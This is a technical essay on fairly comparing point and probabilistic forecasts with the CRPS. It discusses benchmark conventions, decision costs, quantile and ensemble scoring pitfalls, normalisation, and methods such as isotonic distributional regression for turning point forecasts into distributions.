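A point forecast gives no spread, so a scorer who adds one is partly scoring their own work. The CRPS can score the forecast as issued, without a special rule, because a point mass is a distribution. Users also need to know how far off the number may be, so a forecaster who leaves that out has told them less and, on this view, deserves a worse score.

Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) take this position in *LiveHouse-TS*. Their benchmark scores twelve forecasting models on live data such as river flow, air quality and Bitcoin prices, using only outcomes that arrive after the forecast. It computes the CRPS from nine quantiles, at levels from 10% to 90%. If a model gives only a point forecast, the benchmark uses that number for all nine quantiles. The nine levels average 50%, so twice the average pinball loss equals the absolute error. Wen and colleagues argue that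 repeating the point forecast adds no artificial uncertainty and that the scores are "directly comparable". Their overall ranking also gives mean squared error the same weight as the CRPS. A point model that has a lower squared error than a probabilistic model but a worse CRPS therefore ties with it on that task.

However, the paper is not consistent about this. According to an appendix on how models enter the benchmark, software instead builds an approximate distribution for point-only models from repeated calls or resampled past errors. For Gaussian errors, the choice between the two treatments changes the score by about 29%. The separate CRPS ranking avoids the problem by including only the eight models that can produce quantiles or samples themselves.

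The scores also need to be in the same unit to be compared directly, and the published ones don't seem to be. For Bitcoin prices, all twelve models have average percentage errors between 0.8% and 2%. Yet five models have a CRPS between 0.008 and 0.018, while the other seven are between 0.099 and 0.136. Reducing a correct distribution to its median can at most double its score, so a tenfold gap probably comes from different units.

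In economics, *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) follows the same convention. It scores theories with the CRPS, which reduces to the absolute error when a theory predicts a single value. Treating the prediction as a point mass seems easier to defend for a theory that allows only one outcome than for a forecaster who states a median, because only the theory rules out other outcomes.

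### The case against

A forecaster who says "20 °C" when asked for the median has answered the question. Scoring that answer as a point mass, with all the probability on 20 °C, attributes to the forecaster a distribution they almost certainly do not believe. Organisers who ask for medians should therefore score everyone's median by absolute error.

Gneiting and colleagues think it is better in principle to announce the target or the penalty before anyone makes a point forecast. The announcement matters less when forecasting a distribution, because under every strictly proper score, forecasters expect to score best by reporting the distribution they believe.

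Opponents of the point mass also argue that users may lose very little when a forecast omits its spread, because anyone with a record of the forecaster's past errors can estimate it. Gneiting and colleagues postprocessed the single values from ECMWF's high-resolution weather model, and the resulting forecasts had an average CRPS close to that of ECMWF's operational ensemble, which runs the model many times to estimate the uncertainty. Their method had a small advantage because it was fitted to the same outcomes that it was scored on. The argument fails where there is no record, as with a new forecaster or a one-off event, because only the forecaster can say how uncertain the number is.

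Fairness also depends on what the organisers invited entrants to submit. If they announce the CRPS and accept distributions, it is fair to score a single number as a point mass, because the entrant could easily have improved the forecast by submitting a distribution. It is much less fair to take medians that someone issued years ago for another purpose and put them in the same table.

The two sides also disagree about how people use a point forecast. Supporters of scoring it as a point mass assume that people act on the number as given, while opponents assume that people can correct for its likely error.

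### A decision that needs more than the median

Suppose a shop orders stock for one day. Demand is Gaussian with a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 20, and the forecaster knows this. Each unit of unmet demand costs the shop 9, and each unit left over costs it 1.

If the shop orders the median, 100 units, its average shortage and average surplus are both 8.0 units. The expected cost is 9 × 8.0 + 1 × 8.0, or 79.8 with unrounded figures. Ordering one more unit saves 9 if demand is higher than the order and costs 1 if it is not, so the shop should keep adding units until the chance of running out falls to 10%. That order is the 90% quantile, 125.6 units. The average shortage is then 0.95 units and the average surplus 26.6 units, so the expected cost falls to 35.1, a saving of 56%.

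The saving depends on how unequal the two costs are. In the table below they always add up to 10, so ordering the median costs 79.8 in every row.

| Cost of a missing unit | Cost of a surplus unit | Best order | Expected cost of best order | Saving over the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100.0 | 79.8 | 0% |
| 6 | 4 | 105.1 | 77.3 | 3% |
| 8 | 2 | 116.8 | 56.0 | 30% |
| 9 | 1 | 125.6 | 35.1 | 56% |
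| 9.9 | 0.1 | 146.5 | 5.3 | 93% |

Swapping the two costs gives the same savings, but the shop orders less than 100 instead of more. If the costs are equal, the best order is the median, and the shop saves nothing more by knowing the rest of the distribution.

Suppose the cost of a missing unit is spread evenly between 0 and 10 across many shops. If each shop orders the quantile that suits its own costs, the average cost is 56.4. If they all order the median, it is 79.8. The saving is 29.3%, the same as the Gaussian gain in CRPS, because each shop's cost is ten times a pinball loss and the CRPS is twice the average pinball loss. The two average costs are therefore five times the expected CRPS of 11.3 and five times the median's MAE of 16.0, respectively.

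### Which users gain

Scoring a point forecast by its absolute error is therefore the same as calculating the average cost to shops that all order exactly the number forecast. Laio and Tamea make the same assumption when they derive the CRPS from the costs of flood protection.

A user who behaves like this does gain from having the distribution. A shop with costs of 9 and 1 that would otherwise have ordered 100 units saves 44.7 a day on average, even though the distribution's median equals the point forecast.

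Many users allow for error in a point forecast. A shop that has compared past forecasts with past sales knows that the errors have a standard deviation of about 20. It can order 25.6 units more than the forecast and pay 35.1 on average, so it would gain nothing from receiving the distribution.

The distribution still helps such a shop if some days are harder to forecast than others. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 on half the days and 30 on the other half, and only the distribution shows which days are which.

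| What the shop does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Orders the median | 79.8 |
| Adds the best fixed margin, 25.8 units | 42.1 |
| Orders each day's 90% quantile | 35.1 |

Replacing the fixed margin with the daily distribution saves 17%, far less than the 56% saving over the bare median. If we compare the distribution with the bare median on CRPS, we attribute the whole gain to probabilistic forecasting, including the part the shop could have achieved with its own records.

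*Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value (2015)* describes users as taking a probability "at face value" if they compare it directly with their cost-loss ratio, without further information about how reliable the forecasts are. Treating a point forecast as a point mass likewise assumes that users take it at face value.

This assumption can change which forecaster a user should choose. Suppose a second forecaster knows more about demand, so that the errors have a standard deviation of 15 instead of 20, but issues only a median. In a joint table of CRPS scores, the median gets 12.0 and the distribution 11.3, so the distribution ranks first. That ranking is right for a shop that orders exactly the median it is given, which pays 59.8 with the more accurate median and 35.1 with the distribution. It is wrong for a shop that adds a margin based on past errors, which pays only 26.3 with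 the more accurate median.

### Should every cost ratio count equally?

The CRPS weights all cost ratios equally and also fixes the sum of the two costs at the same total for every user, so a shop with expensive goods counts no more than one with cheap goods. No actual group of users is likely to match this exactly. The saving is below the 29.3% average at about 60% of the levels, and far above it for users with very unequal costs.

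Laio and Tamea's alternative, a plot of expected cost against the cost-loss ratio, shows where the difference arises. A single-number forecast gives a straight line. Its height at a ratio of one half is the forecast's MAE, and its slope is twice the forecast's average bias, so an unbiased forecast gives a flat line, like the constant 79.8 in the stock example. A distribution gives a curve that is highest near the middle and falls towards zero at both ends. In Laio and Tamea's forecasts of the Tanaro flood, the single numbers were too low on average, so the line was highest for people with the most to lose from a flood, and the advantage of the probabilistic forecasts was especially clear for them.

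A scorer who knows something about the forecast's users can also change the weights. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen describe two ways to do this. A *quantile-weighted* CRPS multiplies the pinball loss at each level τ by a weight, such as τ² to emphasise the upper tail. A *threshold-weighted* CRPS multiplies the squared difference at each threshold by a weight, such as 1 above a flood warning level and 0 below it.

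Quantile weights suit the shops because each quantile level corresponds to one ratio of shortage cost to surplus cost. The next table shows average costs for different groups of shops, with equal weight on the levels within each group. It also shows the best single number for each group, which is no longer the median if shortages cost the shops more than surpluses do.

| Shops that count | Best single order for the group | Average cost: median | Average cost: best single order | Average cost: distribution |
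|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100.0 | 79.8 | 79.8 | 56.4 |
| Missing units cost more than surplus units | 113.5 | 79.8 | 63.6 | 56.4 |
| Missing units cost over 9 times as much | 132.9 | 79.8 | 20.6 | 19.7 |

Laio and Tamea objected that half of the ratios are unrealistic for rivers. The second row excludes the corresponding half for the shops, and the gain over the median is still 29% because a Gaussian distribution is symmetric. But a forecaster who knows about these users would not give them the median, and the gain over the best single number for the group is 11%. In the last row, the gain is 75% over the median and only 4% over the best single number.

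A large weighted gain may therefore show only that the point forecaster answered a different question. The more alike the users are, the less they need a distribution, provided the forecaster knows their costs. If they all have costs of 9 and 1, a point forecast of 125.6 serves them as well as the full distribution. Yet its expected absolute error is 27.5, compared with 16.0 for the median, so this useful forecast would rank last in an ordinary joint table.

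Threshold weights can give a very different result, even when they also emphasise high demand. If all the weight is on thresholds above 125.6 units, the expected score is 0.95 for the median of 100 and 0.90 for the distribution, a gain of only 5%. The gain is small because a flat "no" is nearly always right this far into the tail.

*Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* illustrates the reason with a rain forecast. If the probability of rain is 10%, only users with a cost-loss ratio below 10% should take precautions, and everyone else acts as if the forecast were "no rain". The threshold-weighted score still averages over all of these users, though the distribution changes what only a few of them do. Threshold weights select which events matter, so someone who wants to represent people with a lot to lose from a shortage needs quantile weights, which select users.

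Trying to emphasise extremes by scoring only the cases in which an extreme outcome occurred rewards forecasters for exaggerating. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen demonstrate this with simulated outcomes from a Gaussian distribution and a competing forecast whose upper tail is deliberately too long. That forecast ranked first when they scored only the outcomes above a high threshold, but last when they scored every case with a CRPS that gave double weight to thresholds in the upper tail.

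Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen cite a 2017 study by Lerch and colleagues, which found limited benefits from weighted scores in tests of whether two forecasts perform equally well. Weights can still make a result easier to interpret, but the choice of weights can change the measured gain from 5% to 75%, as in the stock example. Organisers should therefore choose the weights before seeing any scores.

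If the decision is known, a scorer can grade a forecast by the decision's result. *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value* (2025) defines a "downstream score" as the profit from the action that would be best if the predictive distribution were correct. For the shop with costs of 9 and 1, this score is the negative of the daily bill. A forecaster who recommends an order of 125.6 and one who supplies the whole distribution would then get the same score.

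## Which calculation choices distort the comparison?

Even when papers agree on how to compare forecasts, a published gain can be wrong, because they compute the CRPS from quantiles or samples and then rescale it in different ways. A correct Gaussian forecast should have an average CRPS of 0.564 standard deviations, compared with 0.798 for its median, a gain of 29.3%. The choices below can make the same forecast appear 6% worse or 84% better than its median.

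### A missing factor of two

Some competitions and software report the average pinball loss, which is half the CRPS. When the forecast is the correct Gaussian, this average is 0.282 standard deviations. Comparing it with an MAE of 0.798 standard deviations makes the gain appear to be 65%.

Omitting the factor of two also changes rankings. A calibrated Gaussian forecast then beats a point forecast even if the standard deviation of its median's errors is up to 2.83 times that of the point forecast's errors, when the correct limit is 1.41 times.

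Halving the distribution's score doesn't distort the comparison if the point forecast's score is halved too. The median's pinball loss is 0.399 and the distribution's average pinball loss is 0.282, which is again 29.3% lower. The comparison is distorted when one forecast is scored by pinball loss and the other by absolute error. A correct distribution cannot gain more than 50% over its own median, so a larger gain across many cases is a good reason to look for a missing factor of two.

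### Too few quantiles

Many evaluations use only the nine deciles, from 10% to 90%, as Wen and colleagues do in their live benchmark. For a correct Gaussian forecast, the expected pinball loss is 0.399 at the median, 0.175 at the 10% level and 0.027 at the 1% level. The deciles leave out the outer levels, where the losses are smallest, so the average loss is too high. The point forecast's score does not change, so the measured gain shrinks.

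| Quantile levels, equally weighted | Score of a correct Gaussian | Apparent gain over the median |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 20%, …, 90% (9 levels) | 0.617 | 22.6% |
| 5%, 10%, …, 95% (19 levels) | 0.591 | 25.9% |
| 1%, 2%, …, 99% (99 levels) | 0.570 | 28.6% |
| 5.6%, 16.7%, …, 94.4% (9 levels) | 0.569 | 28.7% |
| The COVID-19 Forecast Hub's 23 levels | 0.503 | 36.9% |
| All levels | 0.564 | 29.3% |

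The fourth row also has only nine levels, but each sits in the middle of one ninth of the probability scale, and the result is as accurate as with the 99 percentiles. The Hub's levels cause an error in the other direction. They include 1%, 2.5%, 97.5% and 99%, so equal weights give the tails too much influence and lower the average to 11% below the CRPS. Bracher and colleagues, however, saw little difference between the two scores in a plot of their example.

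Drawing more samples from the model does not correct this. With 100,000 samples instead of 100, the software estimates each decile more precisely, but it still averages over the same nine levels.

The error is large enough to reverse a ranking. In the earlier example, a distribution forecaster with a standard deviation of 4 °C beat a better-informed point forecaster with a standard deviation of 3 °C, by 2.26 to 2.39. With the nine deciles, the distribution scores 2.47 and loses. Two distributions that differ only outside the central 80% also get the same score from the deciles, even if one badly misjudges the extremes.

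Computing the CRPS on a grid of thresholds is much less likely to distort it than using a grid of quantiles. Andrychowicz, Espeholt and colleagues (2023) introduced MetNet-3, a neural weather model that gives a probability for each of many narrow bins, in *Deep Learning for Day Forecasts from Sparse Observations*. They computed the CRPS by summing the squared differences at the bin edges and multiplying by the bin width, which was 1 K for temperature. Even for a Gaussian with a standard deviation of only one bin width, this sum gives an expected score of 0.564, which is correct to three decimals.

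### Small ensembles

Weather models and many neural forecasters supply a set of possible outcomes instead of a formula for the distribution. The usual way to score such an *ensemble* of M members is to put the members into the distance form of the CRPS. The average distance from the outcome comes out right, but the spread term averages over all M² pairs, and M of those pairs compare a member with itself. Their distance is zero, so the spread term is too small by a factor of 1 − 1/M. If the members are random draws from the correct distribution, then

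expected plain CRPS = (1 + 1/M) × expected CRPS of the distribution.

| Members | Plain CRPS | Gain over the true median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.128 | −41.4% |
| 2 | 0.846 | −6.1% |
| 3 | 0.752 | 5.7% |
| 10 | 0.621 | 22.2% |
| 25 | 0.587 | 26.5% |
| 50 | 0.575 | 27.9% |

An ensemble of two members drawn from a perfect distribution scores worse than the distribution's median, while an ensemble of three scores better. Both comparisons use the true median, which a forecaster with only two samples does not know. The median of the two samples has an MAE of 0.977, and the two-member ensemble scores 13% better than that. The result for a small ensemble therefore depends heavily on how the competing point forecast was obtained.

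*Dr-CiK* (Tang, Williams and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can find documents that improve a forecast. It draws 25 sample paths from each forecasting model and scores them with the plain formula, which worsens the score of a correct distribution by 4%. This effect matters more when the comparison includes ensembles of different sizes. Andrychowicz and colleagues compared MetNet-3, which outputs a whole distribution, with ensembles of 50 and 10 members. If the members were draws from correct distributions, the formula the team used would have worsened the ensembles' scores by 2% and 10%, respectively.

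The *fair CRPS* divides the sum over pairs by M(M − 1) instead of M², which leaves out the comparisons of a member with itself. Its expected value for draws from the correct Gaussian is 0.564 for any ensemble of two or more members. It estimates how the underlying distribution would score with unlimited draws.

The fair CRPS is suitable for ensembles whose members are random samples, but not for those whose members were chosen deliberately. With two members, it is zero whenever the outcome falls between them, no matter how far apart they are, so a forecaster who submitted −1,000 °C and 1,000 °C would get a perfect score every day. For deliberately chosen values, such as a list of quantiles, the plain formula is the right one because the list itself is the forecast.

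### One member among many

The fair CRPS formula divides zero by zero when a forecast has only one member. Lima, Koukoula and colleagues (2026) used this score, which they credit to a 2014 paper by Ferro, in *Stress-Testing Dynamical and Generative Downscaling Using Subseasonal Extreme Precipitation Forecasts*. They scored forecasts of two Swiss storms, made up to three weeks ahead. Their data included one control run of the European weather centre's model and 50 runs with slightly altered starting conditions. For the single control run, they dropped the spread term, so its score was its absolute error.

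Each of these scores is reasonable by itself, but the absolute error evaluates the one number that the forecaster issued, while the fair CRPS evaluates a distribution that the forecaster has only sampled. If all the members are draws from the same correct Gaussian, the expected score is 1.128 with one member and 0.564 with two. Adding a single run halves the score, whereas under the plain formula it would fall by only a quarter.

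With 50 members the two formulas nearly agree, so the choice between them matters less than the use of a single run, which is a poor point forecast. Replacing a random draw with the median lowers the expected error by 29.3%, and replacing the median with the whole distribution lowers the remaining error by another 29.3%, for a total reduction of 50%. Only the second reduction is a gain from forecasting a distribution. Three weeks ahead, a control run is probably little better than any other member, so the ensemble's measured gain in a comparison like this one can include both reductions.

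### A formula that depends on the zero point

Comparing every pair of samples is slow when there are thousands of them. Some programs therefore use an equivalent expression for the spread term,

½ E|X − X′| = 2 E[X F(X)] − E[X],

which only requires sorting the samples. The code must then supply a value of F for each sample, and the obvious choice is i/M for the i-th smallest of M. This makes the CRPS too low, compared with the plain formula, by the average of the samples divided by M.

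The error therefore depends on where the scale starts. For the example forecast of 20 °C with a standard deviation of 3 °C, the expected score with 100 samples is 1.51 °C instead of 1.69 °C. In kelvin, the same forecast has an expected score of −1.22, although a CRPS can never be negative. The formula also favours whichever model predicts higher values. Replacing i/M with (i − 1)/(M − 1) removes the problem and gives exactly the fair CRPS.

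### The mean in place of the median

To compare a set of samples with a point forecast, or to find its gain over its own median, we have to reduce the samples to one number. Tang and colleagues take the mean of the samples and score it by absolute error. This is harmless for a Gaussian distribution. With 25 samples, it is slightly better than taking the median, because sampling noise raises the MAE of the mean by 2% and that of the median by about 3%.

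For skewed quantities, the mean is a poor choice of point forecast, and the distortion grows with the skew. In the earlier log-normal example, with a log-scale of 1, using the mean raised the apparent gain from 24% to 32%. With a log-scale of 2, it raises the apparent gain from 12% to 38%, and most of that 38% comes from using the mean instead of the median.

Andrychowicz and colleagues avoided this in 2023. They took the median of each forecast distribution, for both their own model and the ensembles, because the median minimises the MAE of a perfect model. They reported no MAE for precipitation because they considered it unsuitable for very skewed distributions. The median would still have been the right number to score, but it would have shown little because it is zero wherever rain is unlikely.

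The reference forecast in a skill score can cause the same problem. Lima and colleagues measure skill relative to a single number, the mean summer rainfall at each grid point. If it rains in one period out of ten, always by the same amount, issuing the distribution of past rainfall every day would earn a skill of 50%, as in the earlier example of a rare event, even though this forecast uses no information about the current weather. This figure does not apply to their results, because the two storms they studied were far from typical, but part of any skill measured this way can come from the weakness of the reference.

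### Different denominators

Benchmarks that cover many kinds of data cannot average errors in degrees with errors in dollars, so they first divide each score by a scaling factor. They often divide the point forecast's score and the probabilistic forecast's score by different factors, which can distort the measured gain.

The *mean absolute scaled error* (MASE) divides the MAE by the average error that a naive forecast, such as one that repeats the last value, makes on past data. The *weighted quantile loss* divides twice the average pinball loss by the average size of the outcomes. A third method divides each model's score by the naive forecast's score on the test data.

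In the shop example from the previous section, demand has a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 20. Suppose each day's demand is independent of the last. The correct median has an MAE of 16.0 units, and the correct distribution has a CRPS of 11.3. A naive forecast that repeats yesterday's sales has an MAE of 22.6.

| Scores reported | Median | Distribution | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
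| Both in units of stock | 16.0 | 11.3 | 29% |
| MASE and weighted quantile loss | 0.71 | 0.11 | 84% |
| Each divided by the naive score, naive forecast is a single number | 0.71 | 0.50 | 29% |
| Each divided by the naive score, naive forecast has a correct spread | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0% |

In the last row, the naive forecaster also forecasts a distribution, centred on yesterday's sales and with the right spread for its errors, so its CRPS is 29% below its MAE. Dividing the model's CRPS by the naive CRPS, and the model's MAE by the naive MAE, removes the whole gain, even though the model's forecasts are the same in all four rows.

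*GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024), a widely used benchmark for general-purpose forecasting models, normalises in this third way. It tests 17 models on 97 combinations of dataset, sampling frequency and forecast length. It divides each model's CRPS by that of a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same point in the last cycle. For point forecasts it does the same with the mean absolute percentage error, not the MAE, so the two columns differ in their error measures as well as their denominators.

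On the longest forecasts, the neural model PatchTST has 0.962 in the percentage-error column and 0.437 in the CRPS column. Treating the difference as a gain would give 55%, which is more than a correct distribution can gain over its own median. For economic and financial data, another model, N-BEATS, has 0.863 and 0.986, which would be a loss of 14%. Neither figure measures the gain from forecasting a distribution. Each column was designed only to rank the models within it. The benchmark also averages each model's CRPS rank over the 97 combinations, but ranks don't show the size of a difference.

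Models that produce single values need to be adapted before their CRPS can be fairly compared with that of probabilistic models. For the neural networks they trained on each dataset, Aksu and colleagues added a small component that outputs a distribution, or made their own modifications. The scores are therefore for probabilistic versions of those models and include the effect of the changes. VisionTS, a pretrained model that treats forecasting as completing an image, shows why adaptation matters. On short forecasts its normalised CRPS is 0.820, while the largest version of the probabilistic model Moirai has 0.602, which is 27% lower. Two equally well-informed models could differ by that much if one reported the correct Gaussian distribution and the other only its median, scored as a certainty.

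Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) built a successor called TIME from 50 datasets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used. It records quantile-based scores for every test window, so scores are easier to match case by case than with a table of averages. The researchers also warn against trusting scaled errors too much. In one of their examples, a forecast has a seemingly good MASE of 0.662 but misses the sharp spikes that are the most distinctive feature of the series.

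### Denominators that depend on the outcome

Tang and colleagues divide the absolute error and the CRPS by the same number, the average size of the outcomes over the forecast period, which does not change the ratio between the two scores on each task. But the forecaster does not know this number in advance, and the same error is penalized less when the outcomes turn out to be large, so forecasters have a reason to shift their probabilities towards low values.

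Suppose a single outcome will be 10 or 20 with equal probability. An honest forecast has an expected scaled CRPS of 0.188. Claiming that 10 has a probability of two thirds lowers this to 0.167, so the scaled score is no longer proper. The incentive to misreport is weaker when the denominator averages over a long period, because the average is easier to predict. Percentage errors have a stronger form of this flaw because they divide by each outcome separately.

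*Dr-CiK* also caps each scaled error at 5, separately for each measure, so that a few very large errors don't dominate the average. Suppose a model has a scaled MAE of 7 and a scaled CRPS of 4.95 on some task. The gain is 29%, but capping the MAE at 5 reduces it to 1%. If both scores exceed 5, the measured gain is zero, so capping can hide the gain on the tasks with the largest errors.

### What a paper should state

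Two quick tests catch most of these errors. If every quantile or sample given to the program is the same number, it should return the absolute error. If the program is given many draws from a standard Gaussian, and the outcomes come from the same distribution, the average score should be about 0.564 for the distribution and 0.798 for its median. The second test catches the error from using deciles, which the first test misses.

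Readers cannot run the program on their own cases, so a paper needs to state:

- the exact formula for the distribution's score, including any factor of two and the quantile levels
- the number of samples or ensemble members, whether the CRPS is plain or fair, and how a single member was scored
- whether the point forecast is a median, a mean or a single model run
- how models that give only single values received a CRPS
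- what each score was divided by, and any cap on large errors
- the MAE and CRPS before rescaling, for the same cases and in the same unit

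## How can a point forecast be turned into a distribution for a fair comparison?

An evaluator can build a distribution around a point forecast using the typical size of the forecaster's past errors. In the earlier temperature example, the less accurate forecaster had the lower expected CRPS, 2.26 against 2.39, because the better-informed forecaster issued only a median, which was scored as a certainty. If the evaluator replaces that median with a Gaussian centered on it, with a standard deviation of 3 °C to match its errors, the expected CRPS falls from 2.39 to 1.69 and the better-informed forecaster ranks first.

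The conversion methods differ in what they assume about the errors and in whether the spread can change from one forecast to the next.

### Methods with a fixed spread

The simplest method centres a Gaussian on the forecast and uses the root-mean-square of past errors as its standard deviation. If the forecast is 20 °C and the last five outcomes differed from their forecasts by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 7 °C, the standard deviation is 3.3 °C. This method assumes that errors are symmetric, centred on zero and equally variable every day. In this example, it assigns a 10% chance to temperatures below 15.7 °C, although none of the five outcomes fell more than 2 °C below its forecast.

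Adding the past errors themselves to the forecast requires no assumption about the shape of their distribution. The forecast distribution is then 18, 19, 20, 21 and 27 °C, each with a probability of 20%. Lipiecki and Uniejewski (2025), in *Isotonic Quantile Regression Averaging for uncertainty quantification of electricity price forecasts*, call this historical simulation and trace it to financial risk measurement in the 1990s. The method reproduces skewed errors and corrects a constant bias, but it still assumes that errors have the same distribution whatever the forecast is, and it gives no probability to an error larger than any on record.

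*Conformal prediction* uses past errors to construct intervals with guaranteed coverage. Given 99 past errors, the evaluator sorts them by absolute size and takes the 80th, say 4 °C. If the point forecast is 20 °C, the interval from 16 to 24 °C has an 80% chance of containing the outcome, because the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The new and old errors must be exchangeable, meaning that their order in time carries no information. A sudden change, such as an energy crisis in a price series, violates this condition. The guarantee is also an average over all forecasts, so the intervals can be too narrow on unsettled days and too wide on calm ones.

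CRPS needs the whole distribution, so an interval alone does not determine it. In *Postprocessing of point predictions for probabilistic forecasting of day-ahead electricity prices*, Lipiecki, Uniejewski and Weron (2024) split the probability outside the interval equally between the two sides, which assumes symmetric errors. In *Easy Uncertainty Quantification (EasyUQ)*, Walz, Henzi and colleagues (2022) use a version of conformal prediction that first corrects the forecast with a straight-line fit and then keeps the sign of each error. In practice this is very close to adding past errors to a corrected forecast, so the two papers' results for "conformal prediction" come from somewhat different methods.

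### Methods whose spread can vary

*Quantile regression* fits a separate line for each quantile level τ:

τ-quantile of the outcome = a + b × point forecast.

The evaluator chooses a and b to minimise the pinball loss at that level over past cases. Suppose the 10% quantile of an electricity price is 0.8 times the forecast and the 90% quantile is 1.2 times the forecast. A forecast of 50 euros then has an 80% interval from 40 to 60 euros, and a forecast of 200 euros has one from 160 to 240 euros. The method assumes that each quantile changes linearly with the forecast. Because each level is fitted separately, the lines can cross, and users then sort the quantiles into increasing order.

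*Quantile regression averaging* puts several point forecasts into the same equation, each with its own weight. The spread can then also depend on how much the forecasts disagree. Lipiecki and Uniejewski combined 25 forecasts this way, using versions of the method that drop unhelpful forecasts. The lowest of the 25 was more often useful for the lower quantiles and the highest for the upper quantiles, so the predictive distribution tended to widen when the forecasts were far apart.

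An evaluator with access to a model's inputs can estimate a separate spread for each forecast. Camporeale and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the standard deviation of a Gaussian around each point forecast. They minimised a combination of the CRPS and a measure of calibration, because choosing the spread with the lowest CRPS for each past case would always give a standard deviation of 1.20 times the error. Every outcome would then be 0.83 standard deviations from the centre of its distribution, so the forecasts could not be calibrated.

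*Isotonic distributional regression* (IDR) needs only the point forecasts and outcomes. It assumes that when the forecast rises, every quantile of the outcome rises or stays the same, but it doesn't assume a particular distribution shape or a linear relationship between forecast and outcome. Walz and colleagues call the method EasyUQ when its only input is a single point forecast.

| Method | What it assumes | Can the spread vary? |
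|---|---|---|
| Gaussian with past error variance | Gaussian errors, centred on zero, with constant variance | No |
| Past errors added to the forecast | The same error distribution every day | No |
| Basic conformal prediction | Exchangeable errors; symmetric ones if it has to supply quantiles | No |
| Quantile regression on one forecast | Each quantile is linear in the forecast | Yes, with the forecast |
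| Quantile regression on several forecasts | Each quantile is a weighted sum of the forecasts | Yes, also with their disagreement |
| IDR on one forecast | No quantile falls when the forecast rises | Yes, with the forecast |

IDR's assumption is mild but can fail. If the correct distribution has a standard deviation of 1 °C when the forecast is 20 °C and 3 °C when it is 21 °C, the 10% quantile falls from 18.7 to 17.2 °C as the forecast rises. Walz and colleagues argue that the spread usually varies too little for this to matter much.

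A more important limitation is that every method in the table that uses a single forecast gives the same distribution to any two days with a forecast of 20 °C, even if one is in a settled spell and the other has a storm approaching.

### Isotonic distributional regression by hand

Four cases are enough to show how IDR works, as Lipiecki and colleagues do in a diagram. Suppose the forecasts were 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the outcomes were 1, 3, 2 and 4. For each threshold, we write a row of numbers in order of forecast, with 1 if the outcome was at or below the threshold and 0 otherwise. IDR assumes that the probability of an outcome at or below the threshold cannot increase as the forecast rises, so each row must not increase from left to right.

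| Threshold | Outcome at or below threshold, cases 1 to 4 | Fitted probability, cases 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, ½, ½, 0 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

Only the row for threshold 2 breaks the order, because it rises from 0 to 1 between cases 2 and 3. IDR pools these two values by replacing both with their average, ½. In longer lists it keeps pooling until no increase remains. The result has the smallest sum of squared differences from the original zeros and ones of any values that respect the ordering. The CRPS adds up these squared differences over all thresholds, so no other set of distributions that respects the ordering has a lower mean CRPS on these cases.

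Reading down a case's column gives its distribution. The distribution for case 1 puts all its probability on 1, and the one for case 4 puts all of it on 4. Those for cases 2 and 3 each put half on 2 and half on 3. The CRPS is zero for cases 1 and 4 and 0.25 for cases 2 and 3, so the mean is 0.125. The original point forecasts have an MAE of 0.5. An uninformative forecast that gives each of the four outcomes a 25% probability in every case has a mean CRPS of 0.625.

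The score has fallen by 75%, although a correct distribution can gain at most 50% over its own median. The extra improvement occurs because IDR changes the central forecast as well as adding a spread. In cases 2 and 3, the middle of the new distribution is 2.5, which misses each outcome by 0.5 instead of 1. This change lowers the MAE from 0.5 to 0.25, and the spread then halves the score again. The difference in score between a point forecast and its converted version can therefore include the effect of correcting the forecast itself.

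The fit also uses the outcomes that it is scored on. To see how much this lowers the score, we can leave out one case at a time, fit IDR to the other three and score the case left out. For a new forecast between two old ones, IDR interpolates between their distributions. For one outside their range, it uses the distribution of the nearest old forecast. If we leave out case 1, its forecast gets the distribution of case 2, half on 2 and half on 3, and the outcome of 1 gives a CRPS of 1.25. The other three cases also score 1.25, so the mean is ten times the original 0.125 and far worse than the MAE of the unconverted forecasts. Four cases are far too few for real use, but they show why a score on the fitted data differs from a score on new data.

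*On the Calibration of Isotonic Distributional Regression* (Biegert, Resin and colleagues, 2026) evaluated each of IDR's predictive cumulative distribution functions at the observed outcome, as in the calibration check described earlier. On new cases, even with plenty of data, the values clustered at simple fractions such as ½, ⅓ and ⅔ instead of spreading evenly between 0 and 1. The clusters form because each fitted probability is an average of zeros and ones over a pool of cases, and pools of many different sizes can produce the same simple fraction. The usual charts with 10 to 20 bars hide them. Smoothing the distributions removed the clusters but introduced other departures from calibration. In the paper's wind forecasts, smoothing changed the CRPS only from 0.4397 to 0.4395, so the flaw matters little for comparisons by CRPS.

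### Tests on temperature and rain

Walz and colleagues converted forecasts from ECMWF's high-resolution model, which gives a single value for each place and time, into distributions. They fitted each method to earlier years and scored it on later ones. The temperature forecasts cover the whole globe at a height of about 1.5 km, and the rain forecasts are for Frankfurt airport. The table shows the mean CRPS, which equals the MAE for the unconverted forecast.

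| Forecast | Temperature, 3 days ahead (K) | Temperature, 5 days ahead (K) | Rain, 1 day ahead (mm) | Rain, 5 days ahead (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single forecast, unconverted | 0.998 | 1.543 | 1.125 | 1.686 |
| Gaussian with fixed variance | 0.748 | 1.153 | 1.244 | 1.724 |
| Conformal prediction | 0.731 | 1.123 | 0.886 | 1.129 |
| IDR | 0.736 | 1.122 | 0.732 | 1.001 |
| ECMWF ensemble | 0.696 | 0.998 | 0.752 | 0.981 |

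For temperature, the choice of method hardly matters. The fixed Gaussian lowers the score by 25% at both lead times, and because it stays centred on the original forecast, all of the improvement comes from adding a spread. IDR and conformal prediction also adjust the centre, but they lower the score by only another percentage point or two. Temperature errors are close to Gaussian and vary little in size, so the fixed Gaussian's assumptions are nearly correct.

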